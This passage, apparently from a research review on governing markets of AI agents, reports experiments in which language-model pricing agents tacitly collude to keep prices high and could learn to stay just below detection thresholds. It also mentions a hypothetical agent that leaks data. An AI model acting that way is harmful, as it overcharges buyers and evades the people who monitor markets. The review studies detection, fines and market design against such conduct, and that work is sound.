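It also doesn't settle how to divide the blame. Suppose C's contract required it to check attachments. The leak wouldn't have happened if either B had attached the right file or C had done its check. Du and Chen's method changes what agents did, reruns the events and tests whether the harm still occurs. In simple cases, an agent's grade is 1 divided by the number of actions that have to change together to prevent the harm. B and C each get 1, because changing either action is enough. If A had also sent the courier the full list by another route, two actions would have to change, and all three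 agents would get ½. These grades measure involvement and needn't add up to 1, so a court couldn't use them directly to split the damages.

Who is responsible can depend on the definition used, even with the same log. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, start from the principle that a party is responsible only if it could have guaranteed that the harm wouldn't happen, whatever the others did. In their example, two factories each dump 20 kg of a pollutant into a river at the same time, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish. Neither could have saved the fish alone, so neither is responsible, whereas Du and Chen's method would give each a responsibility of ½. A marketplace can leave fewer harms with nobody responsible by making agents act in a known order, as priority rules do at road junctions. If the first factory holds back and the second knows this but dumps anyway,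 the second is responsible. Tomašev and colleagues want overseers to be able to trace each harm to its "root decision", but a harm with joint causes may not have a single one.

An agent can also help cause harm without doing anything wrong. For example, a malicious agent could leak data only when a particular rival sends it a message, which would make the rival's innocent message a cause of the leak. Du and Chen therefore count an agent as culpable only if it helped cause the harm and broke a recorded duty, so the operator has to write the duties down in advance. The reruns are exact only when the auditor can fully reproduce the models and their environment. For models that run on a provider's servers, the auditor usually gets a statistical estimate.

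Software can help search a long log, but it still makes many mistakes. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, tested a method on 184 failed runs by teams of agents. In each run, experts had marked the earliest step whose correction would have made the task succeed. For hand-built teams, the method named the right agent in 74% of runs but the exact step in only 33%. For automatically generated teams, it named the right agent in 67% and the exact step in 50%. The method used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, but three newer open models did worse. An operator who relied on this method to issue fines would fine the wrong agent in a quarter to a third of cases.

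### Proof that covers the disputed point

Records can also help before a deal, if one agent can use them to prove something to another. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, models a seller's agent and a buyer's agent that each estimate what a product is worth to the buyer. The seller promises to leave the buyer a share η of that value, based on the seller's estimate *m*ₛ. The buyer insists on keeping a share σ, based on its own estimate *m*ᵦ. The seller's promised price is acceptable only if

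(1 − η)*m*ₛ ≤ (1 − σ)*m*ᵦ.

Two agents that both use a share of 20% will therefore fail to trade at that price whenever the seller's estimate is higher.

Xie separates proof of what the seller's agent knew from proof of which rule it executed. Suppose a product is equally likely to be worth 1 or 3, and the seller's data identify the true value 78% of the time and the buyer's 72%, as in one of Xie's examples. Suppose also that the seller's data indicate 3 and the buyer's indicate 1. The seller asks for 1.60, well below the 2.05 that its promise allows, and the buyer can't work out the seller's data from the price.

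| What the seller proves | Buyer's estimate | Most the buyer will pay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.56 | 1.25 | No trade |
| Its agent followed the pricing rule | 1.56 | 1.25 | No trade |
| Its data pointed to the higher value | 2.16 | 1.73 | Trade |

Here the two sides disagree about the product's value, so proof that the seller followed its rule doesn't help. If the buyer accepted the seller's estimate but suspected the seller's agent of ignoring the promise, only proof that the agent followed the rule would help. Neither proof shows that the seller's data were right or that the promised share was fair.

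Proof can also make both sides less defensive. In one of Xie's numerical cases, without proof, the seller keeps the freedom to charge high prices and the buyer insists on 25% of the value. With proof, the seller commits to lower prices and the buyer accepts 5%. The seller's payoff rises from 0.85 to 1.10, before the cost of the proof. This result depends on assuming that restraint earns the seller 20% of its possible future benefit without proof and all of it with proof. On Xie's figures, the seller would restrain itself only if doing so earned it at least about 69% of that benefit.

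The model predicts that sellers will provide too little proof when some of the benefit goes to others. Suppose more proof would cost the seller 3, earn it 2, and save buyers 4 in checks and mistaken refusals. The seller won't provide it, although the total benefit is twice the cost. The model also predicts that sellers will provide too much proof when it mainly persuades buyers to accept higher prices. If more proof costs the seller 3, earns it 5, and leaves buyers 5 worse off, the seller will provide it even though the two sides together lose 3. An operator that made every kind of proof compulsory could therefore harm buyers.

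Xie has not tested the model on a real market. Doing so would require logs from both sides, because a refused offer in the seller's log could mean that the agents disagreed about value, the buyer's agent made a mistake, or the seller was greedy.

### Coordination that the log doesn't show

Rival pricing agents can keep prices high by responding to one another's prices, without exchanging messages. Even a complete log of such a market would contain only ordinary price changes. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, add that it is very hard to prove whether an agent meant to coordinate or arrived at a profitable pattern by accident. Agents may also communicate in ways that a reader of the log misses.

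Openness can help rivals coordinate. In October 1993, the Danish competition authority decided to publish the prices that individual producers of ready-mixed concrete actually charged. Producers had public list prices but gave many customers large, confidential discounts. The authority hoped that buyers would use the figures to find better deals. In *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination*, Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) studied the published prices of two grades of concrete at 18 sites in three regions. Between January and October 1994, these prices rose by an average of 19%, while consumer prices rose by 1.9%.

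The change was clearest around Aarhus, where the sampled producers had nearly the whole local market. The first figures appeared on 8 April, and prices there rose by 20–25% between April and July. Individual producers' prices had been up to 30% away from the average, but the range narrowed to about 2–4% as the largest discounts disappeared. Producers could win customers with secret discounts without provoking rivals, but once the authority published them, rivals could respond.

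Albaek and colleagues considered other explanations. Construction was recovering, and concrete production was almost 20% higher in 1994 than in 1993. But in 1987, when production was more than 50% above its 1994 level, plants ran at only about 41% of capacity, so a capacity shortage is unlikely. Wages and energy prices hardly moved, and cement became cheaper. Publication is the best explanation, although the researchers had no prices from before 1994 or from regions where the authority published nothing. The authority stopped publishing the figures in December 1996. Albaek and colleagues also cite research on American railways, where freight rates rose after Congress required contract terms to be disclosed.

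Delaying publication may not prevent this, since the Danish figures were typically three months old when they came out. Pricing agents could read a live public log within seconds and match a rival's discount before it had won many customers, so the rival would have little reason to offer one.

### Public logs and logs for auditors

In *Agent Bazaar*, showing shoppers more prices increased competition, whereas publishing prices in Denmark seems to have weakened it. The difference is probably that shoppers in the simulation could compare more current offers, while Danish producers learned about discounts their rivals had kept secret. An operator can therefore show buyers current offers without publishing what each seller charged in past deals. The European Commission made a similar distinction in a container-shipping case that Idowu and colleagues describe. Shipping companies had been signalling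 planned price rises through public announcements, and the Commission made them stop publishing non-binding future prices.

A fully public log lets anyone look for favouritism or missing entries, so nobody has to rely on one auditor. But it also shows rivals each other's discounts and exposes private information, such as the health notes in the group dinner orders or the most a buyer is willing to pay. A log that only an auditor can read avoids most of this, though everyone then depends on the auditor to be honest, competent and willing to challenge the operator.

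An operator can publish the hashes and keep the entries private, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes for sensitive records. Outsiders can then tell whether an entry still matches its published hash, but only the auditor can read it. The operator should mix a secret random number into each hash, because otherwise a rival could work out a logged price by hashing every likely figure until one matched. Publishing hashes doesn't reveal events that nobody logged, so the auditor still needs a second record for comparison.

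Private details also don't have to stay in the log forever. *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps their hashes and the decisions made, so an auditor can still verify the chain. The auditor can then confirm that the system allowed a payment, but can't read the request behind it. The operator therefore has to keep the contents at least until the deadline for disputes has passed.

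Different people can have different levels of access to the records. Tomašev and colleagues would limit market-wide reports of incidents and weaknesses to vetted overseers and approved monitoring software, so that attackers can't use them. The parties to a deal should still be able to read the entries about it. Customers who can't see those entries must rely on the auditor to notice a problem, and in Anthropic's *Project Deal* the people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage.

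## Setting market rules and penalties

An operator can change how rival sellers compete even when it finds nothing to punish in a log of their prices. It can limit what sellers see of each other's prices, send more buyers to those that charge less, remove the advantage of speed, or take money from sellers when prices stay high.

### How prices stay high without an agreement

In tacit collusion, rivals keep prices high or divide a market by responding to one another, without an agreement. The market in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) shows why this can last. Four firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. If each firm chooses the best price for itself given the others' prices, all four charge the competitive price of 1.33 and earn about 0.08 each per round. If they acted as a single monopolist, they would charge 2.05 and earn 0.20 each. A firm that cuts its price to 1.50 while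 the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34, a gain of 0.14. But if the others respond by returning to 1.33, the firm earns 0.12 less per round than it did at 2.05 for as long as the price war lasts. After two such rounds, it has lost more than it gained from the cut. High prices can therefore last as long as each firm expects the others to retaliate.

In 2020, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello showed that simple software can learn this pattern. They used Q-learning, in which a program estimates by trial and error how profitable each price is in each situation. Two such programs settled on prices above the competitive level. When one cut its price, the other punished it, and both later returned to the high price. Such programs often need long training, so they were a somewhat remote threat.

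Language models need no such training. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. The agents saw both sellers' prices and their own sales and profits for the previous 100 rounds, and could leave notes for themselves. The researchers tested two versions of the instructions. Both told agents to maximise their owner's long-run profit, and neither mentioned cooperating. Prices rose above the competitive level under both, and the version that told agents not to undermine profitability brought profits close to a monopolist's. In some runs, the researchers also returned to an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with worries about a price war. The agents then charged more, which is good evidence that fear of retaliation helps keep prices up.

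In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), a language model competed against a simple program that raised its price one step after any sale and lowered it one step after a round without one. From the third round, the model matched the program's price. Equal prices split the customers, so the program always made a sale and raised its price again, and the model followed. By round 21 both were charging the highest price allowed, and neither had needed to send a message or understand the other's intentions. The result comes from a single run.

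The outcome depends heavily on which model sets the prices. Lee ran four-firm markets with cheap models, using as little reasoning as their providers allowed. Markets of Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 72%, and a DeepSeek model 24%. GPT-5 nano captured none, but only because its prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. Its buyers faced the highest prices of all, and an operator that judged the market by sellers' profits would have missed that harm.

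Tacit collusion by software also seems to occur outside the laboratory. Lee cites research by Assad and colleagues (2024) on German petrol stations with one local rival. Margins rose after both rivals adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

### Changing who sells and what they see

More sellers usually make collusion harder. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran markets of DeepSeek agents instructed to value future profits. Prices were 22% above the competitive level with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. But in Lee's markets, four Claude or four Gemini agents still captured most of the monopoly gain, so an operator can't assume that any particular number of sellers is enough to prevent collusion.

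An operator could add a seller of its own. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated part of the GPT-4 experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. It measured prices on an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. Under the instructions that favoured high prices, two agents averaged 0.57. When Garra added a third seller that set random prices around the old competitive level, the index fell to −0.37, which is below even the lower competitive price of a market with such an entrant. Each figure comes from only seven runs. In a real market, someone would have to stock the goods and bear any losses, and an operator with its own shop might start to favour it.

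The evidence is mixed on whether combining different models in a market, which seems a simpler remedy, reduces collusion. The reasoning is that similar agents should find it easier to coordinate. When Keppo and colleagues paired a language model with a Q-learning program, prices stayed within 8% of the competitive level, but pairing a larger language model with a smaller one left prices 21% above it. In Lee's experiment, mixed markets were no less collusive overall than single-model ones. Adding Gemini made markets more collusive than single-model markets of the models they combined, while adding Claude made them less collusive.

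Lee also found that the firm that raises prices may not be the one that profits. Gemini set the highest prices in mixed markets, but it earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which charged a few cents less and took its customers. A fine for whoever raises prices first would therefore fall mainly on the firm that gained least from colluding.

Changing what sellers can see has a more consistent effect. Bichler and colleagues started with agents that saw a full history of their rivals' prices and charged close to the monopoly level, then changed one feature at a time. Hiding the rival's price and replacing the round-by-round history with a summary lowered prices most. Asking the agents for a set of probabilities instead of a single price made little difference. The results varied widely between the five runs of each version, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.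 Keppo and colleagues hid the rival's past prices from one of two sellers. With DeepSeek, the excess over the competitive price fell from 22% to 7%, but with GPT-5-mini it fell only from 57% to 42%.

An operator can stop sending sellers a feed of their rivals' prices, but buyers still need to see current offers, and a seller's agent can pose as a buyer. The operator also cannot control how a seller's software stores past prices. Even if the operator manages to hide rivals' prices from some sellers, prices may stay high. In some of Bichler and colleagues' mixed markets, an agent that saw everything held its price high, and one that saw only its own results learned to sell just below that price.

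Hiding prices could even delay competition between older pricing programs. Bichler and colleagues tested pairs of programs that used the rival's price to work out what every other price would have earned. These pairs reached competitive prices within 10,000 rounds, while pairs without this ability took a median of 600,000. An operator should therefore find out what kind of software its sellers use before hiding prices.

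### Steering buyers towards cheaper sellers

A marketplace decides which sellers a buyer's agent sees first, and can use this to reward price cuts. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, studied such rules in theory and in simulations with Q-learning sellers. The simplest rule gives the cheapest sellers more exposure. A firm that undercuts its rivals then wins more customers than it otherwise would, so it has more reason to undercut a high price.

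In the simulations, this wasn't always enough, because the programs could take turns at being cheapest and share the profits. A rule based partly on past behaviour worked better. Under it, a seller that cut its price won the best position and kept an advantage in later rounds as long as it kept its price low. Rivals had to undercut it by a wide margin to win the position back, which made retaliation expensive. In Lee's example, the price-cutter would keep more of its 0.14 gain because the price war that normally follows would hurt it less.

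The better rule treats sellers unequally, since two firms charging the same price can get different positions. Buyers also see fewer products, and a hidden one might have suited them better. Keppo and colleagues point out that such rules target the behaviour of Q-learning programs, so an operator should test them again on language models.

Steering buyers toward low prices can also push prices too low. In *Agent Bazaar*, shoppers always bought from the cheapest firm they saw, and most firms went bankrupt. An operator could refuse to promote prices below cost, but it seldom knows a seller's costs. If it promotes the lowest price without checking quality, sellers can win promotion by lowering quality to cut their prices.

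### When the first offer wins

Rewarding lower prices does little good if buyers' agents don't compare offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated markets in which agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for up to 300 restaurants or contractors. Each customer's agent searched for suitable businesses, asked them questions, received proposals and paid for one. Depending on the model and the market, agents accepted the first proposal 60–100% of the time, so a business could gain more by answering quickly than by making a better offer. GPT-4.1 was the least biased model when hiring contractors, but it still chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13%.

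Position in the search results mattered much less. When the researchers listed three identical businesses, the strongest models chose each about equally often, but the small Qwen3-4B picked the last one in 57% of restaurant searches and 67% of contractor searches.

Longer lists of businesses led to worse choices. Bansal and colleagues measured customers' gain as the value of a suitable order minus its price. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. The researchers suspect that long lists led agents to contact poorly matched businesses and then accept their early proposals. If so, much of the harm comes from the same first-offer bias, and an operator may be able to reduce that harm without shortening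 the list.

These are 2025 models in a market where nobody learned from past purchases, and newer agents may be more patient. An operator can test this by sending the same agents the same offers in a different order.

Financial exchanges have a similar problem with speed. Most handle orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. When news changes the value of an asset, the fastest trader can buy at the old price before the seller withdraws the offer. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) tracked two investments tied to the same American share index, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. Gaps between their prices typically lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from each gap hardly changed. Traders had spent heavily on speed, which mainly changed who collected the money. Sellers who expect to lose these races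 protect themselves by offering everyone worse prices.

Budish and colleagues proposed collecting orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and matching them all at one price. If one trader is faster than another by a time δ and the interval lasts τ, the speed advantage matters only when news arrives in the last δ of the interval, which is a fraction δ/τ of the time. A one-millisecond advantage in a 100-millisecond interval therefore matters 1% of the time, and traders have to compete on price the other 99%.

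A marketplace for agents could hold all proposals until a deadline and then deliver them together in random order. The strong models treated search results even-handedly, which suggests that this might work, although Bansal and colleagues didn't test it. Random order wouldn't make a biased model choose well, but it would stop any one business from benefiting every time. The rule causes delay, so a buyer in a hurry may go to a marketplace without it. Exchanges that sell faster connections also have little reason to adopt it.

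Batching by itself doesn't prevent collusion. Idowu and colleagues explain that sealed bids help because a firm can secretly undercut the others and win before they notice. If the operator publishes every bid after each batch, rivals can still see who undercut them and punish that firm in the next batch. Publishing only the final price would make this harder.

### Fees and circuit breakers

Some actions cost the agent that takes them little but cost others much more. Suppose a buyer's agent asks 50 sellers for quotes, and each seller spends 2 cents on computing to answer. The search costs the sellers a dollar in total but saves the buyer only 60 cents. A fee of 2 cents per request, paid to the sellers, would make the agent contact only sellers whose answers were likely to be worth at least 2 cents to the buyer. A flat fee also gives an owner no reason to split requests among several identities,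 whereas a free allowance for each agent would.

A fee is hard to set because the same action can be a burden in one case and a service in another. In 2012 Canada's market regulator began charging trading firms according to how many messages they sent. Malinova, Park and Riordan found that the heaviest users sharply reduced their activity, but the gap between buying and selling prices widened. Many of the messages had come from firms that kept offers up to date for other people to trade with. The fee thus reduced the load on the exchanges' computers but made ordinary trades more expensive.

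Circuit breakers are meant to limit sudden harm. During the flash crash of May 2010, a circuit breaker automatically halted trading in a major American share-index future for five seconds, and the price began to recover soon afterwards. The pause gave traders time to withdraw faulty orders and find buyers.

But traders who see a halt coming may rush to sell before it starts. In January 2016 China began pausing trading for 15 minutes when share prices fell 5% and closing the market for the rest of the day when they fell 7%. On the rule's fourth day the market closed after less than half an hour of trading, and the authorities then suspended the rule. The rule probably sped up the falls, though it may not have caused them, since the market was already weak. AI agents could react to an approaching threshold far faster than people, and would probably all know exactly where it was.

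A breaker also does nothing about tacit collusion, because collusion tends to produce stable prices. Idowu and colleagues would therefore let people halt the market when monitoring software raises a serious alarm. This relies on the software recognising collusion, and recognising it is also the main difficulty with fines.

### Fining firms for high prices

Fines can make collusion unprofitable, but their effect on prices depends on how they are calculated. Garra describes a model by Harrington (2005) in which a fixed fine has no effect on the price that a stable cartel eventually charges. The cartel pays the same fine whether it overcharges by a little or a lot, so the fine gives it no reason to charge less. Damages that grow with the overcharge do lower the price.

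Garra tested this by deducting from sellers' profits a penalty that grew the further and longer their prices stayed above the competitive level. The price index fell from 0.57 to 0.08, while a warning that somebody was monitoring the market reduced it only to 0.24. Nobody told the agents about the penalty, and their notes gave no clear sign that they had noticed it. They saw only that high prices had become less profitable. The test conditions favoured the penalty, because the program that set it knew the competitive and monopoly prices exactly.

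*Institutional AI* reports a larger experiment. It uses a Cournot game from Lin and colleagues (2024), in which firms choose how much to produce and the total determines the price. Two firms can each make two products, up to a limit on total output. The price of each product is 100 minus half the number of units the firms make of it. Suppose one firm can make product A for 40 per unit and product B for 50, and the other has the opposite costs. In equilibrium, each makes 46.7 units of its cheaper product and 26.7 of the other. Both products sell for 63.3, and each firm earns 1,444 per round. If each firm instead makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, the price rises to 70 and each earns 1,800. Neither firm has to propose this split, because each can see what the other produces.

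The researchers ran the game with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They tested three pairs of identical models and all three mixed pairs under three regimes. Each pair played 15 times under each regime, for a total of 90 runs per regime. Under the first regime, firms had no rules against collusion. Under the second, their instructions included a written ban on coordinating output, dividing the market or restricting production. The third replaced the ban with a system of penalties.

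A public file, the governance graph, defines that system. It lists every status a firm can have, the changes of status the rules allow, and what each change costs the firm. A program called the Oracle examines how much the firms have produced and opens a case if it finds signs of collusion. These signs are firms changing output together, outputs that stay unusually similar, one firm dominating a product, and a firm concentrating on one product. A second program, the Controller, checks that the graph permits a penalty, then applies and records it.

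Firms started in good standing, and the first penalty was a warning. The next penalties were fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. The last penalty was suspension, which forced a firm to produce nothing for several rounds. A firm could gradually regain good standing through good behaviour, and two clean rounds earned a credit that reduced its fine by one level. Each round, both firms received a notice with both their statuses and advice on how to recover.

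The researchers scored each run from tier 0, no evidence of collusion, to tier 4, severe collusion.

| Result | No rules | Written ban | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The penalties lowered the average tier for all six pairings, and pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. The ban had no reliable effect. Under the ban, the average tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 with two Grok agents but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with two GPT-5 Mini agents.

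That last result is odd, because Keppo and colleagues found that telling GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion moved its prices from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it. The results may differ because an agent in a pricing game can obey by charging less, while in the Cournot game it has to make more of a product that its rival makes more cheaply, which conflicts with ordinary business sense. Written bans can evidently work in some games. But an owner who profits from high prices has no reason to include one, and an operator usually can't see the owner's instructions.

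### What the penalties detected

The tiers measure how far each firm concentrates on one product and how far one firm dominates each product, compared with the equilibrium. The Oracle looks for the same two things, and firms received notices to diversify. The experiment is therefore clear evidence that firms changed the behaviour they were penalised for, but weaker evidence that buyers were better off.

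The difference matters because specialising can be efficient. *Institutional AI* notes that firms in the study by Lin and colleagues often settled on making about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If two firms specialise in different products this way, 85 units of each product reach the market at a price of 57.5. Buyers pay less than the equilibrium price of 63.3, and each firm earns about 1,438, slightly less than in equilibrium, but the outcome would still be scored as severe collusion. The main results don't include prices, so it is unclear how many of the experiment's severe cases were like this. Total profits did fall by 16% under the penalties, but the fines themselves account for part of that.

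It is also unclear how much of the change the fines caused. Firms facing penalties received personal feedback every round, and no regime gave them that feedback without the fines. In the CARP experiment on dishonest listings, the notes to sellers changed their behaviour more than the penalty did. Here too, some firms may simply have followed the advice to diversify.

*Institutional AI* presents the penalties as a deterrent, with firms complying because collusion is unprofitable. In the example above, dividing the market brings a firm an extra 356 per round, about 20% of its profit. A 35% fine outweighs this gain only if the Controller imposes it in at least 56% of the rounds in which the firms collude, whereas a 100% fine is needed in only 20%. The deterrent worked imperfectly, since the Controller took action in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 303 warnings and 427 fines. The firms were learning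 from penalties, or putting up with them, more than they were avoiding them in advance.

The Oracle had advantages that few operators would have. It monitored every unit produced, and its designers knew the costs and demand well enough to calculate what competition would look like, whereas real firms keep their costs private. The designers also adjusted the Oracle's thresholds in trial runs of the same game. Firms with more time to learn might find ways to stay just below those thresholds.

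The Controller was also an idealised enforcer. It could always collect a fine, was impartial and couldn't be bribed. A real operator that earns a commission on each sale may gain from high prices and be slow to punish them. Idowu and colleagues propose separating the people who run the agents from those who set the detection thresholds, and having outsiders review both. Anyone can use the public graph to check whether a penalty followed the rules, but it doesn't show whether the Oracle missed a case.

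When a market has only two firms, suspending one leaves the other as a monopolist, so buyers may pay more during the suspension. The Controller suspended a firm only 12 times and refused 244 other requests because the signs of coordination hadn't lasted long enough. In a larger market, the remaining firms could serve the suspended firm's customers, but it would be harder for the Oracle to distinguish firms that were coordinating from those just following the market price.

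### Telling collusion from useful cooperation

The same pattern can be harmful in one market and useful in another, which Idowu and colleagues call the boundary problem. In the server experiment, more jobs finished on time when agents spread themselves over two machines, but customers lose the benefit of competition when two shops split a town in the same way. Prices can also move together for innocent reasons, such as rising material costs or two sellers using the same model.

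Idowu and colleagues recommend working out what competition should look like in each market instead of applying one threshold everywhere, though in a new kind of market nobody may know what is normal. An auditor can also rerun the events with something changed, for example by preventing two agents that raised their prices together from seeing each other. If they still raise prices together, a common cause is more likely. If they don't, they were probably responding to each other, and the auditor still has to ask whether anyone outside the group was worse off.

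Idowu and colleagues sort measures against cartels into five groups: sanctions, leniency for those who confess, monitoring, market design, and governance. Leniency has a strong record among human firms. When the European Commission fined a cartel of truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. But AI agents that have learned to set high prices by trial and error may have nothing to confess, since they may not represent their behavior as collusion.

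A proposal by Banerjee (2023), which Idowu and colleagues describe, avoids this by rewarding a price cut instead of a confession. The operator guarantees the revenue of the first seller to cut its price, making up what it loses if the others retaliate. Each seller then has a reason to cut first, and the others gain little by punishing it. In theory, prices fall and the operator never has to pay. But sellers might take turns raising prices, cutting them and collecting the guarantee, so the operator would have to limit how often any one owner could claim.

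Too much enforcement can also do harm. If agents learn that any similar behaviour brings a fine, they may stop cooperation that benefits everyone, such as sharing work or agreeing on delivery times. Idowu and colleagues therefore suggest matching the response to the strength of the evidence. A weak sign of collusion would lead to closer monitoring, a stronger one to an audit and limits on communication, and only a well-supported case to a penalty.

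## Offering contracts and mediators

An operator can punish cheating or collusion only after noticing it. The operator can also let agents bind themselves in advance, by enforcing payments they have agreed on or by making some decisions for them. Agents that care only about their own payoffs may then cooperate because doing so gives them a higher payoff.

### Three ways out of the dilemma

Suppose both agents in the prisoner's dilemma have signed a contract under which a lone defector pays the cooperator 1.5. One agent's payoffs are now:

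| The agent's choice | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 |
| Defect | 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 | 1 |

If the other agent cooperates, an agent gets 2 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. If the other agent defects, it gets 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is better either way, so both agents cooperate and no money changes hands. Any payment above 1 has this effect if the victim can always collect it. If the operator can prove only half of all defections, the payment has to exceed 2, just as the fine did. Unlike a fine, the payment goes to the victim.

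Contracts can also work in larger groups. Suppose three agents each decide whether to put 1 into a common fund, which grows by half and is then divided equally. A contributor gets back only 0.5 from its own contribution, so nobody contributes. If a contract lets every contributor collect 0.3 from each of the other two, contributing still costs a net 0.5 but brings in 0.6 from the others. When all three contribute, the payments cancel out.

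A mediator publishes its plan in advance, and each agent can then cooperate, defect, or let the mediator act for it. If both agents delegate, the mediator cooperates for both. If only one delegates, the mediator defects for that agent.

| The agent's choice | Other delegates | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 3 | 1 |

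Delegating to the mediator is never worse than defecting, and it is better when the other agent also delegates. The mediator needs control over what the agents do, but it doesn't have to collect money.

Repetition needs no third party at all. Suppose that after every round there is a probability δ of another, and that each agent cooperates until the other defects, then defects for ever. An agent that always cooperates expects a total of 2/(1 − δ). One that defects gets 3 now and 1 in every later round. Cooperation therefore lasts if

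2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ ½. If δ is 0.8, cooperating is worth 10 and defecting 7. The threat works only if the agents recognise each other and don't know which round will be the last, because in a known last round they have no retaliation to fear.

### Testing the mechanisms on language models

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared these three mechanisms and reputation. Six models played four games in every possible match-up, three times each, and made more than 50,000 decisions. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, the common fund described above, a trust game in which one player invests and the other decides whether to share the returns, and the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers each gain by setting a price just below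 the other's. The researchers told every agent to maximise its own points.

To set up a mediator or a contract, each agent proposed one, and the agents then voted on the proposals. A winning contract took effect only if every player accepted it. This requirement matters because, as Tewolde and colleagues note, economists have shown that promises of payment don't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma when each side makes them on its own.

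The researchers also proved a theorem that covers all four mechanisms. If a game has an equilibrium and every player would prefer some other outcome, adding any one of the mechanisms creates an equilibrium with that outcome. Repetition and reputation also need a high enough chance of another round, and reputation needs a full enough history. But the theorem doesn't rule out bad equilibria. If all the others reject the contract and defect, an agent can do no better than defect too.

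On the scale below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows results after models that earned higher payoffs have become more common.

| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, including past partners' own histories | 0.227 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, showing only the agent's own recent rounds | 0.321 | Not calculated |
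| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

The ranking changes from game to game. On the same scale, contracts scored 0.88 in the common-fund game, far ahead of mediation (0.47) and repetition (0.33). In the trust game, repetition scored highest (0.89), followed by mediation (0.81) and contracts (0.78). The researchers also ran a stag hunt, in which players only have to settle on mutual cooperation because nobody gains by abandoning it. There, both versions of reputation came within about 2% of the maximum payoff of 5, while contracts had the lowest payoff of any mechanism, at 4.33.

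Some participants can also lose out even when the average is good. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning scored 1.138, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude scored 0.557. In the common-fund game, Claude earned less on average than it would have if everyone had defected, although its results varied widely. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

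### Why equal guarantees gave unequal results

The theorem shows that a cooperative equilibrium exists, but agents still have to find it. Tewolde suggests in an article for the Cooperative AI Foundation that some mechanisms are easier to understand. A contract states the new payoffs outright, and with a mediator, an agent only has to decide whether to delegate. With reputation, an agent has to interpret a partner's history, predict what the partner will do, and choose a response.

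The models' written reasoning supports this explanation. In 58% of their reputation decisions, the models expressed uncertainty about the other players, much more often than under any other mechanism. They also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history, which is the opposite of what a reputation system should encourage. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was its best choice but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

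The details of each implementation mattered too. Agents could choose among several proposed contracts, so one good contract was often enough for the whole group. The reputation systems gave agents no similar way to agree on what a bad record meant or how to treat an agent that had one. The comparison also favoured contracts and mediation because the experiment's software carried them out perfectly and at no cost, whereas under repetition and reputation the players had to punish defectors themselves. Tewolde therefore treats the scores as results for particular implementations and expects that other implementations could produce a different ranking.

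A mechanism can also raise cooperation for a bad reason. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), a follow-up study, researchers told agents how similar they were to the other player. Cooperation generally rose with the reported similarity, but whether the score came from a meaningful test or a random number made little difference. Some models cooperated even when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Anyone who controlled such a score could use it to make agents cooperate with a partner that intended to exploit them.

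### When better-paid agents spread

Owners can replace an agent that earns little with one that earns more. To estimate the effect, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and updated the shares 1,000 times, each time raising the shares of models that earned more against the current mix. If one model's payoff stays 1 point higher than another's, the ratio of its share to the other's grows by about 10% per update.

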